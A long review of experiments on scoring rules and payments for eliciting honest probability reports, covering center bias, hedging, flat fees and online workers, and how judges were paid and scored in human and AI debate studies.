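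### Taking away the question about beliefs

The slider and the question might have confused people, so Danz and colleagues ran another test without either. They asked 162 students to choose one of 11 pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket for an $8 prize, and the tickets' chances of winning were those the binarized rule gives for a report of 0, 10, 20 percent and so on up to 100 percent. The students knew the chance that the red ticket would be the one that counted.

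When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, the best pair gave a 36 percent chance of winning on the red ticket and 96 percent on the blue, or 84 percent overall. About 51 percent of the students chose a pair with chances closer together than that, and 20 percent chose one with chances further apart, so fewer than a third can have picked the best pair. When the red ticket had a 30 percent chance of counting, 38 percent chose chances that were too close together and 19 percent chose chances that were too far apart. Nobody had told these students which choice was best, so the test shows only that most people don't find the best bet unaided. But here too, more students erred towards the middle than away from it, and they can't have misunderstood a question about their beliefs because they weren't asked one.

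In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz and colleagues call this kind of choice a direct test of the incentives and the comparison of groups an indirect test. They conclude that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage honesty.

The quadratic rule also failed the indirect test. In an online version with 60 students in each group, 39.2 percent of reports about uneven odds were false when students saw the payments, and 25.6 percent when they didn't. These figures don't show that the quadratic rule is better than the binarized rule, because Danz and colleagues tested the binarized rule in person and the quadratic rule online.

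They also tested the binarized rule on beliefs that people had formed themselves, by repeating a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund. In it, students add numbers against the clock and then say how they think they ranked in a group of four. Among students who didn't see the payments, men put their chance of having come first 15 percentage points higher than women who had done equally well, consistent with the original finding that men were more confident. Among students who did see the payments, the gap was 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

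Center bias would produce this pattern, because it moves the more confident group further. But the two gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so the change might also be due to chance. If the effect is real, a researcher who used center-biased reports to compare two debate formats would underestimate the difference between them.

### Dividing the blame

Danz and colleagues use three of the groups to estimate where the false reports came from. They start from the 52.8 percent of reports about uneven odds that were false when students saw the numbers.

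Students who saw no numbers still reported falsely 20.3 percent of the time. The payments can't have caused these false reports, so Danz and colleagues attribute them, 38 percent of the total (20.3/52.8), to the task itself, including confusion about the question. The calculator, which combined the two chances, lowered the rate from 52.8 to 39.8 percent. The researchers attribute this drop, 25 percent of the total, to people's failure to combine odds correctly. They attribute the remaining 37 percent, the difference between the calculator group and the group that saw no numbers, to other features of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge.

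The first share is the most secure, because it assumes only that people who were confused without the numbers would have been equally confused with them. The split between the other two is much less certain, because it depends on a 13-point difference between two groups, which has a standard error of about 7 points. The 25 percent might easily be 12 or 37.

It also makes two unlikely assumptions, that the calculator corrected every failure to combine odds and that it had no other effect. The calculator helped most among students who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, so others probably still combined the odds badly. The calculator also showed the overall chance of winning for each report, which might have led some hedgers to report honestly.

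### Attempts to repeat the result

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the center bias. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but they did not test for the bias in new participants.

Lehmann (2025) registered a new experiment, also called *Replication*, which asked people at a conference about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate. Lehmann planned to recruit 140 participants, but only eight took part.

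The most substantial challenge comes from an experiment at Ohio State University, reported in Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. Students answered alone and also in pairs. The two members of a pair had to submit the same number and could discuss it in a chat window, so the researchers could read what they believed and whether they planned to report something else. The experiment compared the binarized rule, a price list, and a bare statement that the truth pays best. The prize was again $8.

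False reports were rare. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 97 percent of students working alone gave the right answer under the binarized rule, 92 percent with the price list and 92 percent with only the statement. For a fair coin, the figures were 85, 92 and 94 percent. In the chats, 8 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule moved away from a belief they had stated, compared with 3 of 61 with the price list. One pair under the binarized rule was discussing how likely students at a prestigious university were to know the capital of Australia. They thought 90 percent but submitted 100, because they looked only at what they would earn if they were right and saw that a report of 100 showed a higher chance of winning.

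These results conflict with the Pittsburgh results less than they appear to, because the two easy questions had answers of 50 and 60 percent. Danz and colleagues found no extra misreporting at 50 percent, and the pull they measured grew with distance from the middle, so it would be small at 60 percent. Healy and Kagel also scaled down the binarized payments so that an honest report earned the same on average as under the price list. By the formula in Healy's lecture slides, an honest report of 80 percent would earn an 88 percent chance of the prize if the claim is true and 58 percent if it is false, instead of 96 and 36. Because the two chances differ less, people have less to gain by evening them out.

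Healy and Kagel also ran a version of the urn task online with about 500 American adults. They suspected that the Pittsburgh screen had encouraged errors, because the true odds appeared in small print and changed from round to round while the payment figures moved with the slider. In their version, people typed a number instead of moving a slider. They conclude that the results depend on the interface, and that the statement alone does well but is not clearly better than the full rules. They ask readers not to call their study a failed replication, because it differed from the original in several ways, including the participants, the pictures and the calculator. The study shows that people can see a binarized rule and remain mostly honest, but it doesn't explain why, in Pittsburgh, adding the payments to an otherwise similar screen more than doubled the false reports for uneven odds.

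### Do price lists do better?

Holt and Smith compared their two-stage price list with the quadratic rule and with the method in which people state a number and a random draw decides which bet they get. Participants had to work out which of two cups a computer was drawing marbles from. The price list produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than the other two methods.

The three methods differed in more than their incentives. Danz and colleagues point out that participants under the quadratic rule had a table showing how each report changed their payment, while participants using the list did not see how a report changed their chance of winning. Given the Pittsburgh results, that difference alone could make the list look better. The wording also varied. Holt and Smith instructed most participants to state the "chances out of 100" that a cup was in use, but told those in one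 version of the quadratic rule only to make a decision based on how likely it was.

Holt and Smith also asked participants to report the known odds before any marbles appeared, but those odds were always even. Between 20 and 33 percent of the reports were false, about the same as the 20 to 25 percent for even odds in Pittsburgh. A test at 50 percent can't detect center bias because 50 percent is already the center, so these figures are little evidence of whether price lists prevent it.

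Healy and Kagel made a more direct comparison with the binarized rule and found little difference in performance. Other evidence is slightly more favorable to this family of methods. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online experiment in which people who were good with numbers made fewer errors with a random-draw method, while the binarized rule did badly at every level of numerical skill.

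### Hedging, confusion or indifference

The hedging explanation is based on the uneven trade-off described earlier. Reporting 70 percent instead of 80 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the likely urn comes up and raises it by 15 if the unlikely one does. Several Pittsburgh students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

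Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this, because the single prize makes it irrelevant. Danz and colleagues also found that the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Hossain and Okui found no such link under the binarized rule either, nor did Erkal and colleagues. (Under the quadratic rule, where theory predicts a link, both of those studies found one, but Danz and colleagues did not.) If people are hedging, they must dislike facing two different chances without knowing which they will get.

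Healy replies that other proper rules also have uneven exchanges like the binarized rule's 5 points for 15. For a small change from a given report, every proper rule has the same ratio of loss to gain. On a price list with equally likely rows, moving from 80 to 70 percent loses 2.5 points if the event happens and gains 7.5 if it doesn't, which is also three to one. If the ratio tempts people to misreport, switching to another proper rule won't remove the temptation, although a rule can present the choice in a way that hides the ratio.

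The reply is correct, but it widens the problem that Danz and colleagues found instead of solving it. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If the experimenter only needs to know whether a belief is above 30 percent, a wrong answer can cost the participant much more than a slight misreport on a fine scale.

Confusion would explain why the calculator helped, and why pairs who could talk to each other usually made fewer errors. It can also produce the same reports as hedging. One Pittsburgh student kept both chances at 75 percent because they thought this would make the most money. The student was mistaken about the odds, but gave the same reports as someone willing to accept lower expected earnings for safety. General confusion can't explain why students who saw no payments made no more errors at uneven odds than at even ones, so if students were confused, it was about the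 payments.

Indifference is plausible because the losses were so small. Reporting 70 percent instead of 80 cost 8 cents on average if the report counted, and since only 2 of the 30 reports counted, the expected cost was about half a cent. Even for a report of 50 percent, the expected cost was less than 5 cents. Losses this small leave room for other motives to decide the report. But indifference alone wouldn't push reports in one direction, and students who knew nothing about the size of the losses were mostly honest.

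Another experiment by Healy and Kagel suggests that the payments may matter little. They tested 60 students with an improper rule, under which someone who believes the probability is 60 percent should report 100. Doing so raises the chance of winning from 52 to 60 percent, a much larger reward for lying than anyone in Pittsburgh had. Nobody told the students which report was best, but 90 percent of them, and all 30 pairs, reported the true 60 percent. In one chat about a different question, a student pointed out that misreporting gave a better chance of winning and persuaded their partner to do it, but such exchanges were rare. Most people seem to report honestly by default, at least when the honest answer is easy to see.

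The results fit a combination of explanations better than any single one. People tend to repeat the odds they have read. Prominent payment figures distract some of them from doing so, and the resulting losses are too small to give them a reason to correct their reports. Some of these people hedge on purpose, while others misread the figures and believe they are maximizing their chances. The experiments can't show how many do each.

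The two research groups give similar practical advice despite their dispute. Healy and Kagel recommend keeping the payment details off the decision screen, as Healy had advised for price lists, and telling people that the truth pays best. Danz and colleagues found that a verbal description did little harm, but they are uneasy about incentives that work best when people don't look at them closely. In the group that was told only that the truth pays best, one student in 60 asked for the payment details afterwards, but people who judge debates for a living would have more reason to ask.

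### What known odds cannot show about a debate judge

Someone who reads "8 in 10" can report 80 percent by copying the number, but a debate judge has to turn an argument into a percentage. The habit of giving the obvious answer, which may account for most of the honesty in these experiments, can't help the judge do that. Danz and colleagues doubt whether people hold exact probabilities. A judge who feels only that a claim is "fairly likely" could report 65 or 85 percent without any sense of lying, and the payments might influence that choice more than they influence a report of known odds.

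Healy and Kagel also warn that a question with such an obvious answer may look like a trick, so some false reports may come from suspicion. A judge asked about a real argument has no reason to suspect a trick. Because participants only have to copy a number, these tests can't show whether a rule makes people read more carefully. They also leave out ambiguity aversion, because the odds are known.

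The experiments with known odds described here only used probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, and the Pittsburgh tests only used those between 20 and 80. Judges will often be almost certain about small subclaims, where the temptation to hedge should be greatest. If the bias toward 50 percent keeps growing as the true probability moves further from 50 percent, the Pittsburgh estimates are too low for these subclaims.

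After students saw balls drawn from the urn, they had to work out the odds, so their reports at this stage are a little closer to judging an argument. Only 7 percent of these reports matched the correct probability, excluding cases where the draws settled the answer. In Healy and Kagel, more than 90 percent of pairs gave a wrong answer after two draws under every payment scheme. When people have to form their own beliefs, reasoning errors are so common that an incorrect report is no longer evidence that someone misreported their belief.

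Danz and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing groups instead of checking answers. When the correct probability was well away from both 50 percent and certainty, students who saw the payments reported exactly 50 percent 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent for students who had only the statement. Both groups had the same evidence, so seeing the payments must have changed the reports. A debate trainer could run the same test without knowing any answers, by showing the payment figures to a randomly chosen half of the judges and comparing the two groups' reports. This would show whether the figures affect what judges report, but not which group's reports are closer to what they believe.

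## Experiments on payment size, hedging and unpaid reports

Students in Pittsburgh who reported 70 percent instead of 80 gave up about half a cent on average. Larger money payments might make people take more care, but theory predicts that under the quadratic rule they also push many risk-averse people's reports further towards 50 percent. Armantier and Treich tested this prediction in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the exchange rate let them offer very large rewards.

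The 301 participants were current or former university students. Each considered 30 events that might result from rolling two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3 and 90 percent. For each event, the participant chose one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't, following the quadratic rule, so choosing a row amounted to reporting a probability. A random draw then decided which event counted for payment.

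The control group could earn up to about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group saw the same large amounts but only imagined receiving them, and got a flat fee of about $6.60. The other four groups had a bonus or a side bet that depended on the event.

The table shows typical reports for two of the simplest events, taken from curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the data. The predictions use the earlier exponential formula with k = 0.8, the value that best matches the control group.

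| Group | People | Event with a 25% chance: predicted | Reported | Event with a 90% chance: predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, up to $9 | 43 | 31% | 31% | 84% | 84% |
| Up to $88 | 43 | 45% | 43% | 61% | 67% |
| Flat fee | 48 | – | 27% | – | 88% |
| $4.40 bonus if the event happens | 41 | 25% | 32% | 79% | 79% |
| $17.60 bonus if the event happens | 44 | 11% | 32% | 61% | 74% |
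| Side bet that doubles the stake | 41 | 31% | 36% | 74% | 78% |
| Side bet that quadruples the stake | 41 | 25% | 33% | 61% | 73% |

### Ten times the payment

Raising the payment tenfold made reports much less accurate. Participants typically reported 67 percent for an event with a 90 percent chance, compared with 84 percent in the control group. The shift is close to what exponential utility predicts. It also rules out these participants having square-root utility and ignoring their other wealth, because the size of the payment would then have made no difference. Andersen and colleagues, who paid people up to $100 for similar reports, also concluded that relative risk aversion rises with income.

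The larger payment did little to reduce ordering mistakes. Armantier and Treich counted how often a participant ranked two neighboring events in the wrong order, for instance by giving a higher report to a 5 percent event than to a 15 percent one. Out of 27 such pairs, participants misordered an average of 6.4 in the flat-fee group, 4.2 in the control group and 3.6 in the highly paid group. Most of the improvement came with the first $9, and the main effect of the next $79 was more center bias.

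The flat-fee group had the least center bias but the most scattered reports, so whether it was more accurate than the control group depends on how many reports the trainer averages. Under the fitted model, a single report on an event with a 25 percent chance was typically off by about 14 percentage points with the flat fee and 12 in the control group. Averaging nine reports cancels much of the scatter but leaves the center bias, and the typical error falls to about 5 points with the flat fee and 7 in the control group. With payments of up to $88, the typical error is about 20 points for one report and 18 for an average of nine.

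These results apply only to money paid by the quadratic rule, because the experiment did not test prizes under the binarized rule or a price list. Armantier and Treich also note that most laboratory experiments pay less than theirs did, so risk aversion may matter less there.

### Harder events, more center bias

The 30 events came in three sets, each with the same ten probabilities. In the simplest set, the dice formed a number from 1 to 100, and one possible event was a number of 25 or less. In another set, participants had to work out the chances for the sum of the two dice. In the last set, a coin toss decided which of two simple events would count.

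Center bias was greatest for the sums. In the control group, the fitted curves give a typical report of 84 percent for a simple event with a 90 percent chance, but only 76 percent for an equally likely event involving a sum. The incentives were identical, so a risk-averse person who knew the odds should have given the same report in both cases. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat odds they find hard to calculate as if they were unknown, and so avoid relying on them. Some participants may also have been unsure of the answer and stayed near the middle.

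This is a problem for correcting reports using practice questions with known odds. A correction based on the simple events would raise the 76 percent report for a sum to 83 percent, but the true figure was 90 percent. Debates are harder to assess than the sum of two dice, so a correction based on dice or colored balls would probably fall even further short for debates.

Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, gives another reason to doubt that risk aversion explains all center bias. In data ranging from laboratory tasks to sports betting and official inflation forecasts, reports moved with an uninformative default answer that the question's design suggested. This happened under incentives that should work both in theory and with real people, so better incentives may not remove all of the bias.

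### Bonuses and side bets

The four groups with a bonus or a bet gave lower reports than the control group, as theory predicts, but only when the event was likely. For a 90 percent event, the typical report fell from 84 percent in the control group to 79 percent with the $4.40 bonus and 74 percent with the $17.60 bonus.

For unlikely events, the bonus made little difference. Someone with k = 0.8 and a $17.60 bonus should report 11 percent for an event with a 25 percent chance, but the typical report was 32 percent, about the same as in the control group. Participants seem to have insured themselves only when they expected to receive the bonus. A debate judge with a stake in a claim may do the same. If so, the stake would distort reports mainly on claims the judge believes, and a check that used only claims the judge doubts would miss the distortion.

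In the side-bet groups, each participant had $4.40 for each event and could bet any part of it. The bet paid either double or four times the stake if the event happened. In theory, the report should stay fixed over a range of beliefs, at 50 percent when the bet doubles the stake and 25 percent when it quadruples it. Reports became less sensitive to the true probability, but they never became fixed. Participants also bet on very unlikely events and rarely bet the full amount on very likely ones.

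Even so, people who bet more on an event tended to shade their report of it more. Armantier and Treich conclude that participants were willing to take a risk on the bet and used the scored report as insurance. In most real settings, a person's stakes in the event will be much larger than the payment for the report, and whoever pays for the report usually can't see those stakes.

### When people notice a hedge

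The same data suggest that some people hedged far more than others. The fitted model includes a term for each participant's tendency to report higher or lower than the rest of their group. The standard deviation of this term was about 2 percentage points in the control group, 3 with the small bonus, 9 with the large bonus, and 11 with the bet that paid four times the stake.

The participants may have differed in whether they saw that they could hedge, or in how much they disliked risk. Either way, a trainer couldn't fix the problem by adding the same amount to every judge's report.

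People also seem to hedge more when the opportunity is obvious. Armantier and Treich cite an experiment by Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann (2010) in which many participants distorted both their reports and their decisions when the opportunity to hedge was strong and easy to see. A trainer who pays for both a verdict and a probability on the same claim creates such an opportunity, and paid judges have many debates to notice it.

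Blanco and colleagues proposed paying for either the decision or the report, chosen at random. In an earlier experiment, Armantier and Treich instead matched each participant with two partners. The participant played a game against one partner and predicted what the other would do, so the result of the game gave no information about how the prediction would score. A debate trainer could similarly pay for a verdict on one debate and a probability on another, as long as the two claims were unrelated. Armantier and Treich describe both remedies as promising but mostly unproven in practice.

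### Paying online workers a flat fee

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, compared a flat fee with two schemes that should work for any attitude to risk. They recruited 470 American workers through Mechanical Turk in December 2019 and split them into three groups of about 155. One group received 20 cents for each of five sets of questions, whatever its members reported. Workers in the other two groups could win 40 cents per set, one group under the binarized rule and the other under the random-draw method described earlier.

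All three groups read full instructions, answered practice questions and moved the same slider. The instructions explained the binarized rule with two random numbers but did not show how each report changed the chance of winning. The two paid groups also read that accurate reports gave them the best chance of the bonus.

For five questions with known odds, such as the chance of a die showing a certain number, reports were about equally accurate under the different schemes. The differences in the first two rows of the table are too small to distinguish from chance.

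| | Flat fee | Random draw | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct reports | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Rated difficulty of the payment rules (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Average time for the whole study | 11.7 minutes | 14.7 minutes | 15.1 minutes |

Workers spent most of the extra time reading and understanding the payment rules. They found the random-draw method the hardest to understand, although Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) class the binarized rule as more complex in their survey. Explaining the binarized rule with two random numbers may have made it easier to understand than usual.

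Accuracy depended much more on who the workers were than on how they were paid. Among college graduates who passed an attention check and did well on a short test of basic probability, 87 percent of reports made for a flat fee were exactly right. That figure was 43 percentage points lower for those who did badly on the probability test. A trainer might gain more by testing judges before hiring them than by choosing a cleverer payment scheme.

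Burdea and Woon found that both paid schemes helped workers without a college degree. Their estimates imply that, among non-graduates who were attentive and good with numbers, exact answers were about 7 percentage points more common with the random draw than with the flat fee, and 10 points more common with the binarized rule. But they also imply that, among attentive non-graduates who were bad with numbers, exact answers were slightly less common with the random draw and about as common with the binarized rule as with the flat fee. So payment seems to have helped only those who could already do the calculation.

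### Fewer reports of 50 percent

Payment made a clearer difference when nobody had stated the odds. The workers said how likely each of four factual statements was to be true, such as the claim that West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Under the binarized rule, reports of exactly 50 percent were 8.5 percentage points less common than with the flat fee, and reports on the correct side of 50 percent were 8.8 points more common. The random-draw method had smaller effects, which might be due to chance.

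The workers also estimated how likely another participant was to have judged each statement correctly. Both paid schemes reduced the share of these estimates at exactly 50 percent, by 8 points with the random draw and 14 with the binarized rule.

Burdea and Woon suggest that people don't know what they believe until they think about it, and that "50 percent" often means they haven't tried. Payment would then make the effort worthwhile. The timings give this explanation little support. If payment made people think harder, it didn't make them think for much longer. On the factual statements, workers took an average of 8.8 seconds per report under the binarized rule, 8.0 with the flat fee and 6.9 with the random draw.

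The drop in 50 percent reports does not necessarily conflict with the Pittsburgh results. The bias toward the center in Pittsburgh appeared mainly when students could see the payments in numbers, and Burdea and Woon deliberately did not show those numbers.

Payment didn't remove political bias. Under all three schemes, Democrats reported that other Democrats had judged the statements more accurately than Republicans had, and Republicans reported the opposite. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 54 and 52 percent. A proper rule would reward the workers for these reports if they believed them. If they were instead exaggerating out of loyalty, a 40-cent prize was too small to stop them.

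*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and the random-draw method with unpaid reports, using events with known odds. Both paid methods took more time and effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid reports, and the random-draw method also reduced accuracy, though by less. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who found the random-draw method difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, but those who struggled with the binarized rule did not.

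Burdea and Woon recommended the binarized rule for unfamiliar questions. The newer result doesn't contradict that advice, because it concerns only questions with known odds. Neither study tested long or difficult material.

### Studies in which payment helped

Other experiments give better reasons to pay for accuracy. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014) had people make a decision and then say how confident they were that it was right. A debate judge who has just chosen a side faces much the same question. Burdea and Woon recount that the random-draw method made the participants' reports significantly more accurate than unpaid ones. *In search of good probability assessors*, which also compares methods for eliciting confidence, ranks the random-draw method best for calibration, for separating right answers from wrong ones, and for consistency across tasks.

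Gächter and Renner (2010) found that payment reduced the noise in people's reports, as it did in Burkina Faso. But Sonnemans and Offerman (2004) found no difference between the quadratic rule and a flat fee. Burfurd and Wilkening (2021) found no overall difference in accuracy between the random-draw method and unpaid reports, although the paid reports lost less accuracy when the task became harder. In earlier work, they found that the random-draw method did worse without a quiz on the rules, so some failures of paid schemes may reflect poor teaching.

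Payment may also make people's reports match their actions more closely. Burdea and Woon draw this conclusion from laboratory research, including the survey by Schlag and colleagues and a comparison of schemes by Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015). Reports under proper scoring rules predicted participants' own behavior better than unpaid reports did, but were no closer to the truth.

That is useful for a debate trainer. Someone who reports 90 percent but bets as though the chance were 70 has probably misstated their belief. If payment brings the report down to 70, it has done what a proper rule is meant to do, even if the claim turns out to be true and 90 percent would have looked more accurate.

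### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. In Burkina Faso, paying for accuracy made reports less scattered but more biased. It would therefore look worse than a flat fee in a study that looked only at the average report, but better in one that counted how often reports were in the wrong order. For training debaters, the bias is usually more harmful than the scatter.

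The effect of payment also depends on how hard the question is. Someone who knows that a die has six sides can work out the odds at once, so payment only adds rules that might confuse them. Effort can help more on unfamiliar questions, and paid reports did best on these online. But payment can't make up for a lack of skill, as the workers who did badly on the probability test show.

Laboratory participants usually receive long instructions under supervision, whereas online workers may be hurrying or doing something else. In Burdea and Woon's study, 12 percent of workers failed a simple attention check, and a third answered at least one question about the meaning of the scale incorrectly twice. A payment scheme that students understand after practice may only distract such workers.

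In most of these comparisons, participants who received a flat fee gained nothing by reporting a high or low number, and a careless answer saved them only a few seconds. People in that situation tend to say roughly what they think, so a proper scoring rule has little dishonesty to correct, but it can still introduce hedging or confusion.

A flat fee has an advantage when a judge has a financial stake in whether the claim is true, because the judge can't use the report to insure against losing a bonus. Judges in the groups with the $17.60 bonus would have had no financial reason to distort their reports if the reports hadn't affected their pay.

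A judge might have a stake in the report itself, such as wanting one debater to win because they share the same politics. A flat fee gives the judge no financial reason to resist that motive. Under a quadratic payment of up to $10, a judge who believes 50 percent but reports 90 percent loses $1.60 on average, which might be enough to discourage the misreport. None of these experiments gave participants such a motive, so they can't show how well flat fees work when judges have one.

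They also provide little evidence about judges who want to finish quickly. Suppose a trainer pays $3 per debate and reading one properly takes 12 minutes. A careful judge earns $15 an hour, while one who glances at the first argument and answers after a minute earns $180. The online workers took between 5 and 14 seconds per report, so they had almost nothing to skip. Their accurate reports on die rolls for a flat fee are therefore weak evidence that a flat fee would get a judge to read to the end.

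## How debate studies have paid judges and used their probabilities

Judges in debate studies spend minutes rather than seconds on each question, so their behavior is closer to what a trainer needs to know about. In every study, researchers had to decide how to pay judges and how to ask them how sure they were. In two studies, the first attempt went wrong and the researchers changed it.

### A bonus for each position of a slider

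The study that paid most directly for confidence is by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Their 16 judges answered questions about short stories, each with two possible answers. They had five minutes for each judgment and could look at the story during that time. Everyone saw short quotations, and on some questions judges also read an argument for each answer, followed by a round of counter-arguments. (The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy.)

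Judges answered on a seven-position slider: complete, moderate or slight confidence in either answer, and a middle position for abstaining. Their bonus depended on the position they chose and on which answer was right. Parrish and colleagues used two bonus schemes, one after the other. The table shows both, along with the beliefs at which each position pays a risk-neutral judge best. A belief here is the judge's probability for the answer they favor.

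| Position | First scheme: right / wrong | Best for beliefs | Second scheme: right / wrong | Best for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $0.15 / $0.15 | up to 57% | $0.20 / $0.20 | up to 71% |
| Slight confidence | $0.30 / −$0.05 | 57 to 62.5% | $0.35 / −$0.17 | 71 to 76% |
| Moderate confidence | $0.45 / −$0.30 | 62.5 to 67% | $0.40 / −$0.33 | 76 to 81% |
| Complete confidence | $0.60 / −$0.60 | above 67% | $0.45 / −$0.55 | above 81% |

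In the first scheme, moving from moderate to complete confidence adds 15 cents if the judge is right and subtracts 30 if they are wrong. The move raises expected earnings when the judge is more than twice as likely to be right as wrong, which means a probability above about 67 percent. Parrish and colleagues give the thresholds for abstaining and for complete confidence as 60 and 70 percent because they calculated the earnings in steps of five points.

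Every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a menu of bets, and the slider is a coarse version of such a menu because each position is a bet. It mostly distinguishes between levels of confidence from 57 to 67 percent. A judge who is 68 percent sure and one who is 99 percent sure both do best by choosing the end of the slider.

In the first two rounds, judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, partly because of the bonuses. Judges who gave an answer were right about 80 percent of the time. A judge with that record would earn 36 cents a question by always choosing complete confidence, more than by always choosing any other level.

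In a survey, several judges wrote that they disliked appearing indecisive, or that they thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. Acting on these motives cost them little, because a judge with no idea which answer was right earned only 2.5 cents less on average by moving the slider one position than by abstaining.

The second scheme raised that cost to 11 cents. Parrish and colleagues also sent judges a note saying that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and that nobody would be disqualified for abstaining often. Abstentions rose from about 7 percent of judgments to about 23 percent.

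The shares of right and wrong answers both fell. If the questions were equally hard before and after the change, the two drops imply that judges would have been right on about 64 percent of the extra questions they skipped. Under the second scheme, a judge who is less than 71 percent sure earns more by abstaining, so skipping these questions was sensible on average.

None of the debate studies described here randomly assigned judges to different payment schemes. This change of bonuses is the closest any of them came to a comparison, but the effect of the money is hard to isolate because every judge switched at the same time, after some practice, and the note may have had as much effect as the money.

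The second scheme would also work poorly for training. An argument that moves a judge's belief from 50 to 70 percent leaves the slider in the middle, so a debater would get no credit for it.

### Logarithmic scores and an hourly wage

The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues gave their judges, which did not affect pay, included a penalty for length. A judge who put probability p on the correct answer, and who had chosen to continue the debate t times, received

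log₂ p − 0.05t.

A perfect score is zero, and a judge who reports 50 percent without hearing any debate scores −1. The screen showed judges, for each answer, what they would score if it were correct. There was one leaderboard for judges, one for debaters who had defended right answers, and one for debaters who had defended wrong answers.

The 19 participants all worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team and six were on the research team, so they may have cared more about a leaderboard than hired judges would.

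The penalty of 0.05 represents the value of a judge's time. The score is measured in bits, so judges should ask for another round only if they expect it to reduce their uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits. Michael and colleagues reasoned that a judge at 90 percent would gain by continuing even if the next round took them only to 92 percent, because their expected score would rise from −0.47 to −0.40.

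The table compares debates with the sessions in which judges heard from a single expert.

| Setting | Sessions | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Single human expert | 96 | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate between AI systems | 87 | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Single AI expert | 76 | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

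The researchers calculated calibration error by sorting the final reports into 10-percentage-point bands and averaging the gap between judges' stated confidence and the share of answers they got right. With samples this small, chance creates some gap even if every judge is well calibrated.

Judges did not stop when the penalty should have made them stop. In the last three settings, a round brought almost no information, yet judges went on for about four rounds and scored worse on average than if they had reported 50 percent at the start. In debates between people, where another round was usually worth the penalty, they often stopped too soon. A quarter of their wrong decisions came after a single round, and another 8 percent came immediately after the judge changed sides, before either debater could respond. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round,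 which they had not allowed for, also discouraged judges from continuing.

Overconfidence lowered judges' scores about as much as the length penalty did. In debates between people, judges averaged about −0.76 without the penalty. They would have averaged −0.63 if they had chosen the same answers but always reported 84 percent, their actual accuracy. Adjusting reports to the strength of the evidence should score better than a fixed report, but confident mistakes more than outweighed that advantage. When judges reported 95 percent or more, they were right 88 percent of the time, and a wrong report of 95 percent scores −4.3.

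Judges also stated a probability after each round, which the debaters could see. Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to misstate these interim reports, because the rule is proper. However, only the final report counted toward the score, so a judge could pretend to doubt the leading debater to get more evidence from them without a scoring penalty.

### A quadratic score that judges misread

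In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over questions from the same collection. They hired 30 judges, kept 21 after a trial period, and paid them all a flat $35 an hour throughout.

During training, judges saw the correct answer to each question and an overall score calculated with the quadratic rule. The score did not affect their pay. Khan and colleagues hoped it would encourage well-calibrated reports, but judges found it confusing. Many believed they would score highest by reporting the greatest possible confidence on every question.

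They were wrong to think exaggeration would raise their scores, because under the quadratic rule it lowers the average score. But the training may have made their belief look true. Its questions were easier than those in the main experiment, and someone who is right 90 percent of the time loses only 0.0025 on average by always reporting 95 percent. Each time they are right, they can also see that a more extreme report would have scored higher. In the Pittsburgh experiment, students who learned only what their reports had earned also became more extreme over time.

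After the trial period, Khan and colleagues removed the score and told judges to aim for well-calibrated reports. They also paid the judges to spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the main experiment, judges chose the right answer in 88 percent of debates and were underconfident overall.

The flat wage may have had little to do with that. Judges had just practiced calibration, and they could only report probabilities from 5 to 95 percent, in steps of five points. A judge who was certain and always right would still have looked underconfident. Judges also could not report 50 percent, so a judge who had no idea which side was right had to favor one.

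Judges paid a flat wage still gave probabilities that were useful for sorting and combining judgments. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, judges gave an answer a probability of at least 75 percent on 65 percent of the questions, and they were right on 94 percent of those. Khan and colleagues also added up the probabilities that several judges gave to each answer to the same question. This raised accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, and it worked better than counting votes. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so the gain may come from averaging out weak debates as well as careless judging.

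Judges paid a flat wage still have an incentive, because they usually want to keep the job. To avoid relying on known answers, Khan and colleagues chose which judges to keep partly by how often each agreed with the others. Agreement turned out to track accuracy closely. But judges who knew about such a test would have a reason to give the answer they expected most others to give, as they would if a trainer paid them for matching each other.

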